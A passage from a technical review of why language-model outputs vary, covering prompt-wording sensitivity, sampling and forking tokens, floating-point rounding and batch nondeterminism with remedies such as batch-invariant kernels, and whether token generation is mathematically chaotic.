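The gradient ∇log π describes how strongly the log probability responds to each number in the state. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths, which gives an approximate upper bound:

|Δ log π(y)| ≤ ‖∇log π(y|h₀)‖ × ‖Δh‖

If the gradient has length 0.02 and the states are 70 apart, the bound is 1.4. The probability of the correct answer could then change by a factor of up to about 4, for example from 80% to 20%. If the states were identical, the probability could not change.

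Liu and Chu first found that most layers of an image classifier move images of the same class closer together. They thought a language model might do the same with prompts that have the same meaning, but the 11 small models they tested did not. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between the states of such prompts grew from almost zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank over the same layers, but not enough to keep the bound from rising. Liu and Chu conclude that models have to learn each wording separately and do not fit all of them equally well.

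This account is plausible, but the argument has gaps. A high upper bound doesn't mean the probability changes much, because if Δh is at right angles to the gradient, the probability stays about the same however far apart the states are. The approximation is also only reliable for small distances, and 70 may not be small. Liu and Chu scaled the image classifier's states to length one before comparing them, but vectors of that length are at most 2 apart, so the states that were 70 apart can't have been scaled this way. Hidden states in language models usually get longer from layer to layer, which may explain part of the growing distance.

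They also tested the idea directly by forcing the two states to be equal at a chosen layer, which reduced the sensitivity. This confirms that the difference in states carries the effect of the wording, but the setup almost guarantees this result, because the later layers then start from the same state.

Sclar and colleagues provide separate evidence that information about layout survives to the end of the network. A simple classifier could tell which of ten formats a prompt used from the last hidden state of LLaMA-2-7B at least 98% of the time. The format spread tended to be larger when the formats were easier to tell apart in a two-number summary of that state, with a correlation of 0.42 when the prompt contained one solved example.

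A shift in the state, like a rounding error, changes the chosen answer only if it is large enough to overcome the margin between the top two answers. Wording should therefore matter most on questions that a model can only just answer, which fits Gemma-2's much lower agreement on GPQA than on ARC-Challenge.

### Are larger and newer models less sensitive?

Larger models are not reliably less sensitive. Su and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B was more accurate than the 8B version, but its score on a common-sense test varied by 40 points depending on the separator, compared with 29 for the smaller model. Sadrieh cites a similar result for the Llama-2 chat models in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), where the standard deviation across prompts rose from 13.3 points at 7 billion weights to 15.6 at 70 billion. But a study that Alkaeed cites found larger models comparatively robust.

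Kunievsky and Evans measured how much models' answers varied, without judging whether they were correct. They translated prompts about health, travel, finance and other everyday matters through a series of languages and back into English, then compared five Llama and Gemma models. They divided the variance in the answers into shares due to the prompt's intent, its phrasing, and randomness between repeated runs of the same prompt. In larger models, intent usually accounted for a larger share, but the gains were uneven and often modest. Larger models were also more sensitive to phrasing. The shares for intent and phrasing can both rise if a larger model varies less when the same prompt is repeated, because the three shares must add up to 1.

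The commercial models in Hua and colleagues' study look slightly more stable. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the standard deviation on ARC-Challenge was about 1 point for Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-8B, which scored around 83%. It was 0.4 to 0.5 points for the three commercial models, which scored between 94% and 96%. A model that gets nearly everything right has little room to vary, so a test this easy can't measure how sensitive it would be on harder questions. Eliav's results suggest that newer models are still sensitive on questions near the limit of their ability.

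### Reducing the sensitivity

The easiest remedy is a clearer prompt. When Su and colleagues stated in the prompt which separator it used between examples, Qwen2.5-7B gained 14 points on MMLU. Without that statement, line breaks and exclamation marks worked well as separators. This suggests that the problem was partly the difficulty of telling where one example ended and the next began.

Another approach leaves the prompt alone and corrects the output. One method, which Sadrieh describes, gives the model a prompt with an empty question, such as "N/A", to see which answers it favours regardless of content, and then adjusts for this bias. Another method asks the same question in several wordings and combines the answers, but this requires running the model several times for each question.

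Developers can also train a model on many wordings of each request. In a master's thesis, Sadrieh compared ways of doing this on four models from two families. On average, 54% of the variation on individual examples came from the interaction between the wording and the example. The same wording helped on some questions and hurt on others, and was rarely the best or worst for all of them. Searching for one ideal prompt therefore can't remove most of the variation.

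The wordings also interfere with each other during training. For 57% of the trained weights, at least two wordings of the same example would have changed the weight in opposite directions. Ordinary training averages these changes, and the conflicts cancelled about a fifth of their total size. One of Sadrieh's two methods, Prompt-TIES, drops the smallest changes, then averages only those in the majority direction for each weight. If the changes from three wordings are +3, +2 and −1, ordinary averaging gives +1.3 and Prompt-TIES gives +2.5. The other method, Prompt-DARE, drops changes at random and enlarges the rest to compensate.

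When training adjusted all of a model's weights, these methods nearly halved the variance between wordings on individual examples, with little loss of accuracy. Halving the variance reduces the standard deviation by about 29%, so a good deal of sensitivity remains. Simply training on more wordings raised average accuracy the most but did not reliably make individual answers more consistent. Sadrieh also tested two methods that directly penalise a model for treating different wordings differently, but their gains on the training data did not carry over to the test data.

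## Why do outputs differ under sampling, and even at temperature zero?

A trained model can give different answers to the same prompt, usually because the program draws each token at random. Greedy decoding removes the random draws, but the output can still vary because the hardware doesn't always round the model's arithmetic in the same way.

### What temperature does to the draw

Because the temperature T divides the logits before they become probabilities, lowering it shifts probability towards the highest-scoring token. Suppose three tokens have logits of 3, 2 and 0:

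| Token | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 70.5% | 87.9% |
| B | 2 | 26.0% | 11.9% |
| C | 0 | 3.5% | 0.2% |

Two independent runs pick the same token 57% of the time at temperature 1 and 79% of the time at 0.5. If a text contained ten such choices in a row, the runs would agree on all ten only 0.3% of the time at temperature 1 and 9% of the time at 0.5. After the first disagreement, the two runs draw from different distributions.

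### Tokens that change the answer

Two texts can use different words and still reach the same conclusion. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) looked for "forking tokens", the tokens that change the conclusion. They had GPT-3.5 answer a question with greedy decoding. At each position in the answer, they took every token with a probability of at least 5%, had the model finish the text 30 times from each one, and recorded the final answers. An abrupt change in the mix of final answers from one position to the next marks a fork.

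In one question, the model had to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until the 34th token, where the model wrote "Mia", the start of the name of an actress born on the same day in 1967. After that, it almost always gave the wrong answer. Other tokens that changed the likely answer were harder to anticipate. In a problem about electricity use, the most likely final answer depended on whether the model opened a bracket to add unnecessary detail.

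Bigelow and colleagues also estimated how likely a sampled text is to get through without drawing a token that greatly changes the mix of answers. If hₜ is the total probability of such tokens at position t, this survival rate is

S = ∏ₜ (1 − hₜ)

With an hₜ of only 2% at each of 80 positions, the survival rate is about 20%. They tested 30 examples for each of seven tasks:

| Task | Answers with at least one abrupt change | Average survival rate |
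|---|---|---|
| Tracking coin flips | 0% | 20% |
| Joining the last letters of names | 63% | 30% |
| Algebra (AQuA) | 30% | 33% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 27% | 18% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 43% | 13% |
| Questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA) | 32% | 26% |
| Short stories | 7% | 27% |

The coin-flip results show no abrupt changes but a low survival rate. Both can occur if many positions each carry a small risk of going wrong. No single position then changes the mix of answers much, but the risks add up over the whole text.

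These figures may overstate how sudden the changes are. Bigelow and colleagues weighted each continuation by its probability, although likely continuations already turn up more often in a random sample, so a few of the 30 continuations can dominate the estimate. The figures also come from GPT-3.5, an old model, and nobody has shown that the rates are similar in current ones.

### A rounding example

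Greedy decoding rules out forks caused by random draws, but rounding errors in the logits can still cause them. Many models run in BF16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Between 1 and 2, neighbouring BF16 numbers are about 0.0078 apart. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give an example in which the order of addition matters:

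- (0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1 is 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078.
- (0.0016 + 1) + 0.0027 gives 1.0016 after the first addition, which rounds to 1. Adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which rounds to 1 again.

In FP32, the ordinary 32-bit format, both orders give the same result. Suppose this sum is the logit of token A, and token B has a logit of exactly 1. The first order gives A the higher logit, but the second ties A with B, and the program may then choose whichever comes first in its vocabulary.

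Real systems calculate more precisely than this example suggests. Zhu, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference*, examined the instructions that graphics processors execute. They found that most of the important operations calculate in 32 bits internally and lose precision mainly when they round their results to 16 bits for the next operation. This rounding removes most tiny differences but greatly enlarges a few. For example, 1.003906 rounds down to 1 in BF16, while 1.003907 rounds up to 1.0078, so a difference of one millionth becomes nearly 0.008 in the input to later layers.

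### Why the order of addition changes

Unpredictable timing in the processor is usually not why generated text varies, according to Thinking Machines Lab, although it is a common explanation. The idea is that the processor's many units finish at unpredictable times, which would change the order in which their results are added. But when the lab repeated the same large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor, every result was identical to the last bit.

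The variation comes from the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. The server uses small programs called kernels for operations such as matrix multiplication, and a kernel may split up its sums differently depending on the batch size. With many requests, each processor unit can add up a whole row of numbers by itself. If there are too few requests to keep every unit busy, the kernel may divide each row among several units and then combine their subtotals, which changes the order of addition. The answer to one user's prompt can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service, even though the calculation uses nothing from their prompts.

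Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, an open model with 235 billion weights, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts of 1,000 tokens each, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

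Batch effects can also happen to disappear at some text lengths and batch sizes. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) tested a half-billion-weight model on texts of different lengths. Processing a 384-token text in a batch of 8 or 16 instead of alone changed the gap between the top two logits at about 54% of positions, but a batch of 32 changed nothing. With 512 tokens, none of these batch sizes changed the gap. Someone who tested only 512-token texts could wrongly conclude that the system was deterministic.

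### How small the margin has to be

Suppose token A has the highest logit and token B the second highest, and rounding changes them by e_A and e_B. Then B overtakes A if

e_B − e_A > z_A − z_B

The right-hand side is the top-two margin. If the margin is 0.05, errors of −0.03 for A and +0.03 for B reverse the order, but errors of +0.03 for both do not.

Yuan and colleagues give an example from two runs in BF16. In the first, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the second, "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%. The natural log of the ratio of these probabilities gives the gap between the two tokens' logits, which was 0.125 in the first run and practically zero in the second. BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are spaced 0.125 apart, so the change is about what we would expect if a single logit had moved by one rounding step.

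Such near-ties are rare at any one position. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty compared 32,640 next-token choices made alone and in a batch of 32, using FP16, a 16-bit format with finer steps than BF16. The top token changed in 62 cases (0.19%), all with a margin below 0.05. Margins that small made up 4.3% of the choices. When the same texts were run alone twice, nothing changed.

If each token independently had a 0.19% chance of changing, a 500-token answer would have about a 61% chance of containing at least one change, and a 10,000-token chain of reasoning would almost certainly contain one.

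The size of the rounding errors matters too, because whether the chosen token changes depends on the error relative to the margin between the top two logits. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, compared BF16 with FP16 and found that the errors built up inside the network were about as large when the chosen token changed as when it did not. The margin determined whether it changed. In 59 of 100 mathematics prompts, a small model wrote different texts in the two formats, and in 30 of these the top two logits were exactly tied in BF16 where the texts split. Zhu and colleagues compared errors of very different sizes and found that answers began to flip often once the error passed a threshold. The findings are compatible because Du and colleagues compared steps with similar errors, so mainly the margins varied.

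### How much greedy results vary

Yuan and colleagues tested four models with 7 or 8 billion weights on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. They used greedy decoding with 12 combinations of two processor types, two or four processors, and three batch sizes. The table shows the standard deviation in accuracy across the 12 settings, in percentage points:

| Model | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
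|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |

The first two are reasoning models, which write long chains of thought, so there are many more chances for a near tie to occur. In BF16, the first model's answers to the same problem also varied in length, with an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens.

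The figure of 9.15 points is high in large part because the test has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points. If every problem were an independent coin toss, the standard deviation would be 9.1 points. Rounding therefore changed this model's score about as much as independent random draws could, and the estimate may be somewhat high by chance. On a test of 500 mathematics problems, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of only 1.04 points in BF16, although more than 90% of its answers differed in wording somewhere across the settings, compared with only 2.2% in FP32.

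Averaging over enough random samples nearly removes the effect of hardware on the score. When Yuan and colleagues averaged the scores of 64 sampled answers to each AIME problem, the standard deviation across six hardware settings was below 0.9 points for every model and number format, and BF16 was no longer consistently worse than FP32.

Du and colleagues isolated the effect of number format by switching from BF16 to FP16 while keeping the hardware, prompt and model the same. Repeated runs in one format produced identical text, but between 49% and 100% of prompts, depending on the model and task, produced different text in the two formats. The models had between 1.1 and 12 billion weights, so these percentages may not apply to much larger ones.

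Switching from BF16 to FP16 changed whether Qwen2.5-3B answered correctly on 19 of 100 school mathematics problems. Nine were correct only in BF16 and ten only in FP16, so the total score rose only from 27% to 28%. As with networks trained from different seeds, a stable average can hide many individual changes. But outputs with different text often have the same result. Only 26% of the programs that Qwen2.5-3B wrote for a coding test were identical in the two formats, but 98% had the same pass or fail result. For Llama-3.2-3B, which scored 66% on the mathematics problems, only 2% of answers changed between right and wrong.

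### Making greedy output repeatable

The most direct remedy is a batch-invariant kernel, which adds numbers in the same order however many requests arrive together. For a sum over 1,000 earlier tokens, it might always use three blocks of 256 and one of 232, instead of dividing the sum evenly among a number of units that depends on the load. When Thinking Machines Lab used such kernels, all 1,000 of its generated texts about Feynman were identical. But generating 1,000 short answers with an 8-billion-weight model took 42 seconds instead of 26, even after the developers had improved one of the kernels. Outputs can also still differ between processors or software versions, which may add the numbers in different orders.

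LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a program for serving language models, adopted this approach. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) reports that SGLang's deterministic mode generated 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second in offline tests. The mode also slows down users who don't need it. The server generated 931 tokens per second with 11 ordinary requests at once, but only 415 when one of the 11 required repeatable output, because all of them then had to use the slower kernels.

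Gond and colleagues propose verified speculation, which corrects the output after fast generation:

1. The server generates a few dozen tokens with its ordinary fast kernels.
2. It recomputes these tokens together in a batch of fixed size, so that the order of addition is always the same.
3. If the two versions differ, it keeps the text up to the first mismatch, takes the recomputed token there, and discards everything after it.
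4. It replaces the stored intermediate results with the recomputed ones and continues.

The check is fast because the processor can handle existing tokens in parallel, whereas it has to generate new ones one at a time. When one of 11 requests had to be repeatable, this system produced 911 tokens per second. In the worst offline test, where every request had to be repeatable, it redid about 11% of the tokens. These results come from the system's own developers and cover only one 8-billion-weight model.

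Higher precision reduces rounding errors. Running everything in FP32 nearly eliminates the variation, but Zhu and colleagues found that it made generation 4.2 to 13.1 times slower. Their method, HEAL, splits each number into a 16-bit value and a 16-bit correction so that fast 16-bit hardware can process both. It reproduced task results as reliably as FP32 but still increased the time per token by 70% to 120%. Yuan and colleagues instead store the weights in 16 bits and convert them to FP32 just before each calculation. This uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged.

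Du and colleagues recompute the last step, which turns the hidden state into logits, in FP32 only when the top-two margin is below 0.001. This happens at about 1% of tokens and adds less than 4% to the running time. It raised the share of mathematics prompts on which the small model gave identical texts from 41% to 63%. It can't do more because the hidden states in the two formats may already differ too much for an exact final step to correct. The benefit disappeared with eight or more requests in a batch.

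A model can also learn to avoid near ties. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty add a penalty to the usual training loss:

L = L_usual + λ max(0, m − (ℓ₁ − ℓ₂))

Here ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the two highest logits, m is the desired margin and λ is the weight of the penalty. With m = 0.75, a margin of 0.2 adds 0.55λ to the loss, and a margin of 1 adds nothing. They set m to twice the 99.9th percentile of the rounding effects they measured, since rounding might lower A's logit while raising B's.

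Training with this penalty reduced token changes by 35% and lowered the share of answers that differed between batch sizes from 53.8% to 38.1%. It adds no computation when the model runs, but accuracy fell by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points. The remaining changes occurred at margins as large as before, so the penalty makes changes rarer but does not eliminate them. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty trained only very small models this way. Wider margins also raise the probability of a model's first choice, so sampled answers would probably vary less.

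### Repeatable answers and hidden alternatives

None of these methods makes a model less sensitive to its prompt, except perhaps training for larger margins, which nobody has tested for this purpose. The models in Hua and colleagues' study changed some of their answers when the prompt template changed, even under greedy decoding. So getting the same answer twice from a repeatable system is no evidence that the answer is correct or robust.

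Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stochastic CHAOS* that deterministic inference is misleading, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible answer and a fixed output shows only one. If a model gives a dangerous reply to a prompt 1% of the time under sampling, greedy decoding may never produce it, while 300 independent samples would include at least one about 95% of the time. Fixed output also rules out methods that sample several solutions to a problem and choose the most common answer.

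This is a strong argument against judging a model by one greedy answer per prompt, which is what most of their evidence concerns. It is a weaker argument against repeatable computation, because a repeatable system can still sample. Gond and colleagues describe a sampler that generates its random numbers from a seed, so the same prompt and seed always give the same text. A tester can then draw 300 answers with 300 seeds and reproduce any dangerous one exactly to study it.

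Uncontrolled rounding doesn't reveal the alternatives hidden at temperature zero either. If two tokens have probabilities of 70% and 30%, their logits are about 0.85 apart, far more than the typical rounding effects in these experiments. Sampling at temperature 1 would produce the second token 30% of the time, but rounding at temperature zero would almost never produce it. Joshi and colleagues similarly want the distribution of answers to stay the same across seeds, hardware and batches, so that the variation reflects the model's uncertainty and not numerical noise.

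## Is text generation chaotic in the mathematical sense?

Changing a single token can make two otherwise identical texts diverge, and several recent papers describe this as chaos. Mathematical chaos also requires bounded, non-repeating behaviour and a positive Lyapunov exponent. Whether a language model meets these conditions depends on which process we examine. A difference can grow from layer to layer while the network computes one token, or from token to token as the text gets longer. The clearest evidence of chaos comes from a modified form of generation in which the program never picks a token. Most of this work is in preprints from 2025 and 2026.

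### Why ordinary generation fits the definition badly

To demonstrate chaos, a researcher needs a fixed rule that turns each state into the next and a bounded region that the states never leave. The researcher must also be able to start two trajectories as close together as necessary, then follow them long enough to measure a steady exponential rate of separation and rule out a long cycle. Ordinary text generation poses a problem for each of these requirements.

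Text consists of whole tokens, so two texts can't differ by an arbitrarily small amount. A researcher can slightly change the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model, but under greedy decoding the text stays the same if the change is too small to alter which token scores highest at any step. A Lyapunov exponent describes infinitely small differences, and for those the distance between the two texts is therefore zero.

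The context also grows with every token, so, as Farid points out, generation never returns to an earlier state. In this sense even a text that repeats one sentence forever is "non-repeating". Limiting the model to the last L tokens allows states to recur, but it also forces every greedy run into a cycle eventually. A vocabulary of V tokens allows only V^L different contexts, so the run must at some point revisit one, and from then on it repeats.

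This last objection is weaker than it looks, because it also applies to computed runs of the logistic map, a standard example of chaos. A computer stores the map's values to a limited number of digits, so every run eventually repeats. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and a window of 1,000, the number of possible contexts has more than 5,000 digits, so a cycle could be far too long for anyone to see.

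Other problems are harder to dismiss. The Lyapunov exponent is a long-run average, but a model's answer ends after a finite number of tokens. Sampling also replaces the deterministic rule that the definition assumes with a random one. Treating layers rather than tokens as the steps doesn't help, because a network has few layers and each has its own weights, so the rule changes at every step.

### The theory of random networks

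The idea that neural networks can be chaotic is older than language models. Farid traces it to work from 1988 on random recurrent networks, which repeatedly feed their own state back into themselves. Poole and colleagues (2016) asked a similar question about layers. They studied very wide networks with random weights to find out whether two similar inputs become more or less alike on their way through the network. Each layer multiplies the squared distance between them by about

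χ₁ = σ_w² E[φ′(√Q* · G)²]

Here σ_w² describes how widely the random weights vary, φ′ is the slope of the function that each neuron applies, Q* is the size at which the signals settle, and E is the average over G, a random number from a bell curve. Fifty layers enlarge the squared distance about 9,000 times if χ₁ is 1.2, and shrink it to about one 70,000th if χ₁ is 0.8.

Researchers call the boundary at χ₁ = 1 the edge of chaos. Farid reports that Schoenholz and colleagues (2016) showed that signals travel deepest there, so very deep networks can be trained only near it. The theory describes networks before training and lets the number of layers grow without limit, so it can't establish how a trained model with a few dozen layers behaves.

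Farid measured how training changes the stretching in two small open models, Pythia-70M (6 layers) and Pythia-160M (12 layers). Training made the individual layers stretch differences more, but the direction each layer stretched most grew increasingly different from the next layer's, so much of the effect was lost. His figures imply that the whole network enlarged a difference in its most sensitive direction by a factor of about 200 before training and about 1,000 afterwards. If the layers of the smaller model had all stretched the same direction, the factor would have been on the order of 100 million.

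### What happens inside a single forward pass

A forward pass runs the text so far through all the layers to produce the logits for the next token. Jaca and colleagues at the Budapest University of Technology and Economics measured which parts of the network enlarge a difference and which shrink it. They mainly used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, and a second small model gave similar results.

Attention and the feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately, can both enlarge differences at every layer. Normalisation, which rescales the internal state to a standard size, counteracts them. Its effect on a small difference is

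J = (1/S) P

where S is the typical size of the numbers in the state, and P removes the part of the difference that points in the same direction as the state itself.

For example, if a state is just the two numbers (3, 4), changing it to (3.3, 4.4) makes it longer without turning it, so normalisation removes the change completely. Changing it to (2.6, 4.3) turns it, and normalisation keeps that change but divides it by about 3.5. Residual connections, which add each block's input to its output, carry the original difference forward, so normalisation doesn't erase it.

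Jaca and colleagues tracked a small perturbation through the whole network. It grew quickly in the first layers, levelled off in the middle and shrank in the last few. When they varied its initial size, the resulting difference in the middle layers was almost exactly proportional to that size, except when the perturbation was so small that rounding errors in 16-bit arithmetic dominated. A network can therefore amplify a perturbation considerably and still respond proportionally.

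Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, a preprint from Florida State University, studied what happens near the rounding limit. They changed the input of Llama-3.1-8B by an amount ε in a direction v and computed

D(ε) = ‖f(x + εv) − f(x)‖ / ε

where f is the internal state after the last layer. They describe three regimes. The smallest changes disappear in rounding, and the output stays identical to the last bit. Slightly larger changes produce sudden jumps that depend mostly on rounding. For large changes, such as ε = 0.1, rounding hardly matters, and the response depends on the direction of the change, as ordinary calculus predicts.

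In 32-bit arithmetic, the output typically stayed constant up to an ε of about 10⁻¹⁰. A larger change could trigger what Islam and colleagues call an avalanche. The change either disappeared in the early layers or grew rapidly from there, almost regardless of its direction. They also constructed an input that nearly tied the top two tokens and tested a fine grid of tiny changes around it. The winning token differed in about 16% of pairs of neighbouring grid points, and the map of winning tokens had roughly 800 separate patches.

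These results show how erratic a near tie can be, but "chaotic" describes them only loosely. In the tests with very small steps, the median ratio of output change to input change was zero, while the mean for Llama was several million. Rounding follows a similar pattern. Most tiny changes to a number don't affect the rounded result, but moving from 0.49999 to 0.50001 changes it from 0 to 1, a ratio of 50,000. Rounding isn't chaotic, because chaos requires differences to keep growing as the process repeats, and rounding a second time changes nothing.

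An experiment by Islam and colleagues also suggests that the network is fairly smooth apart from rounding errors. A single estimate of its sensitivity in the most sensitive direction was above 900, although the theoretical maximum was 615. Averaging over 100 passes with tiny random changes to the input brought the estimate down to about 600. They also attribute frequent failures in systems of several cooperating agents to numerical instability, but they did not test this.

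Baek (2026), in *Numerical Fragility in Transformers*, a conference paper from Oregon State University, explains rounding error in a forward pass without any appeal to chaos. To a first approximation, the relative error in the final state is at most

u × Σ_ℓ (M_ℓ / ‖X‖) × ∏_{k>ℓ} (1 + ρ_k)

Here u is the rounding error of the number format, M_ℓ describes how much error layer ℓ adds, ‖X‖ is the size of the final state, and ρ_k limits how much each later layer k can amplify the error. If an error arises in the first of 12 layers and every later ρ is 0.5, the remaining layers can amplify it by a factor of about 86. This factor is fixed for a given model and input, so halving the rounding error halves the limit on the error.

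Baek's estimate based on this formula rose and fell with the measured error in all 18 test runs on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. It was only moderately good at ranking the layers by how much they contributed.

An earlier preprint from Hefei University of Technology, *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models* (Li, Leng and colleagues, 2025), made the much stronger claim that language models are chaotic systems, using a layer-by-layer "quasi-Lyapunov exponent". Part of the evidence is that the internal state of a 14-billion-weight model grows exponentially with depth, by about 32% per layer at first and 8% later. Growth in the size of one state doesn't by itself show that two nearby states move apart relative to their size.

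### Hidden differences and sudden jumps in greedy text

Whether text generation is chaotic depends on how a small difference develops from one token to the next. Jaca and colleagues made tiny random changes to a prompt's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its tokens inside the model. They then had the 1.5-billion-weight model continue the original and changed prompts with greedy decoding, and compared the internal states at each token.

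In about 90% of the pairs, the difference went through the same two stages. At first both runs chose the same tokens, and only their internal states differed. This difference often shrank, which made the exponent measured over those tokens negative. Then one run chose a different token, and the difference jumped. It soon stopped growing because the two texts had become about as different as they could be.

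A smooth exponential curve describes such a jump badly. Jaca and colleagues acknowledge that their exponential fits were generally poor and that the discreteness of tokens "prevents a robust global estimate" of the Lyapunov exponent. They propose counting the tokens before the first disagreement instead. This count is a useful measure of sensitivity, but we can't tell from it whether the process is chaotic.

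Their attention experiment helps to explain the hidden stage. They restricted the model so that each token could draw only on the most recent w tokens:

| Attention window | What happened to the two texts |
|---|---|
| One token | They never diverged |
| Very small | They diverged almost immediately |
| Intermediate | They never diverged |
| Large | They diverged after a delay |

With an intermediate window, the model at first chose the same tokens in both runs. These tokens gradually filled the window and pushed out the changed prompt. Both runs then had the same text in the window, so no difference was left to grow. As long as the chosen tokens agree, each new token enters both runs in exactly the same form, and the difference persists only because later tokens can still draw on the altered prompt.

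This suggests a simpler explanation than chaos. The perturbation may shift the logits slightly at every token without growing much, until the model reaches a near tie that the shift is large enough to reverse. The two explanations predict different delays for smaller perturbations. Suppose a perturbation causes the first disagreement after about 100 tokens. If differences double at every token, a perturbation one-tenth as large needs only about three more tokens to catch up. If the runs are waiting for a near tie, and small margins are spread evenly, it needs ten times as long:

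| Relative size of the perturbation | First disagreement if differences double | First disagreement if the runs wait for a near tie |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 tokens | 100 tokens |
| 0.1 | 103 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
| 0.01 | 107 tokens | 10,000 tokens |

In their main experiments, Jaca and colleagues used perturbations between 0.00025 and 0.0005, a range too narrow to separate the two explanations. The shrinking differences in the hidden stage fit the second explanation better.

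Jaca and colleagues also looked for structure in the sequence of internal states. A recurrence plot marks every pair of moments at which a system is in nearly the same state. In the later layers, these plots contained many short diagonal lines, meaning that two stretches of the text stayed similar for a while and then diverged. Chaotic systems produce such lines, but so would any text that uses the same phrase twice and continues differently. The states in the last layer also appeared to occupy far fewer dimensions than the model has available. This pattern broke down when they sampled at temperature 0.6 instead of decoding greedily. They treat these measurements as indications, not precise properties of the model.

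### A continuous version of generation

Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, a preprint from a company called Praxagent, avoids most of these obstacles by changing how the output re-enters the model. Ordinary generation picks one token and feeds it back. Jones instead feeds back the average of all token embeddings, weighted by their probabilities:

F(x) = Σₜ pₜ(x) eₜ

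Here x is the current input, eₜ is the embedding of token t, and pₜ(x) is its probability at the chosen temperature. For example, if each embedding were a single number, 1 for "yes" and −1 for "no", and the model gave "yes" a probability of 70% and "no" 30%, the next input would be 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Jones calls this average a soft token. The existing method Soft Thinking feeds back a similar average, but only over the most probable tokens.

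The prompt stays fixed, and each new soft token replaces the previous one, so the context doesn't grow. The rule that produces the next soft token is deterministic and never changes. For most of the models it is also smooth, so differences between states can be as small as the arithmetic allows. Each soft token is an average of embeddings, so the state stays bounded. The system therefore meets all the conditions for an ordinary test of chaos.

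To find out whether a small difference grows, Jones computes the derivative of F:

DF(x) = (1/T) · C · J(x)

J describes how strongly the network's final internal state responds to its input. C is the covariance of the token embeddings, which measures how widely the likely tokens differ from each other, and T is the temperature. (This version applies to models that use the same embeddings for input and output.)

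In the example with "yes" and "no", C is 4p(1 − p), where p is the probability of "yes". At a temperature of 0.5, an even split gives C/T = 2, but a probability of 99% gives only 0.08. The same response inside the network can enlarge a difference when two tokens have similar probabilities and almost erase it when one token has nearly all the probability. Jones found chaos at intermediate temperatures. At very high temperatures, dividing by T always shrinks differences. At very low temperatures, one token usually has nearly all the probability, and the loop behaves like greedy decoding.

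Jones ran two copies of the loop a tiny distance apart and reset the distance after every step to keep it small. A setting counted as chaotic if the copies separated at a positive average rate over 300 steps and the loop showed no cycle of up to 32 steps. Jones varied the temperature and also added a fixed vector to the internal state, which is called steering. In one closely studied range of settings for Qwen2.5-0.5B, 30% met the criterion. In a larger range, the copies typically separated at an exponential rate of about 0.3 per step, so differences doubled roughly every two or three steps.

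A long irregular phase can eventually end in a cycle, so Jones ran 192 randomly chosen chaotic settings from that closely studied range for 100,000 steps. Of these, 143 did not settle into a cycle, and the rest did after hundreds to tens of thousands of steps. For most practical purposes, it hardly matters whether a run would settle after 100,000 steps, because no answer is that many tokens long.

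Varying the temperature alone, without steering, produced chaos in 11 of the 14 models that Jones tested this way. Steering in random directions worked about as well as steering towards philosophical topics. In one test, chaos appeared with all 19 prompts, although the settings that produced it differed greatly between prompts. Steering also produced chaos in a model with 70 billion weights.

Settings that produced chaos lay next to settings where the loop repeated itself. Reading off the most probable token at each step gave "is it is it" for one repeating loop and "The existence" in paragraph after paragraph for another. At a nearby setting, the text alternated irregularly between "The question" and "The existence". As Jones changed the settings, some cycles repeatedly doubled in length before chaos began. The intervals between these doublings shrank at nearly the same rate as in simple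 chaotic maps like the logistic map.

Jones proved that a few of the repeating loops exist and attract nearby states, using a method that strictly bounds all rounding errors. There is no such proof for the chaotic settings, where the evidence for chaos is numerical but strong. A second implementation of the same computation gave similar exponents.

### What chaos does to repeatability

A chaotic loop should amplify rounding errors, and a repeating loop should suppress them. Jones tested this by running each loop twice in 64-bit arithmetic and changing only how the program grouped the loops into batches. The table shows how many pairs ended up more than 1% apart:

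| Model | Chaotic loops | Repeating loops |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 190 of 192 | 10 of 192 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 24 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

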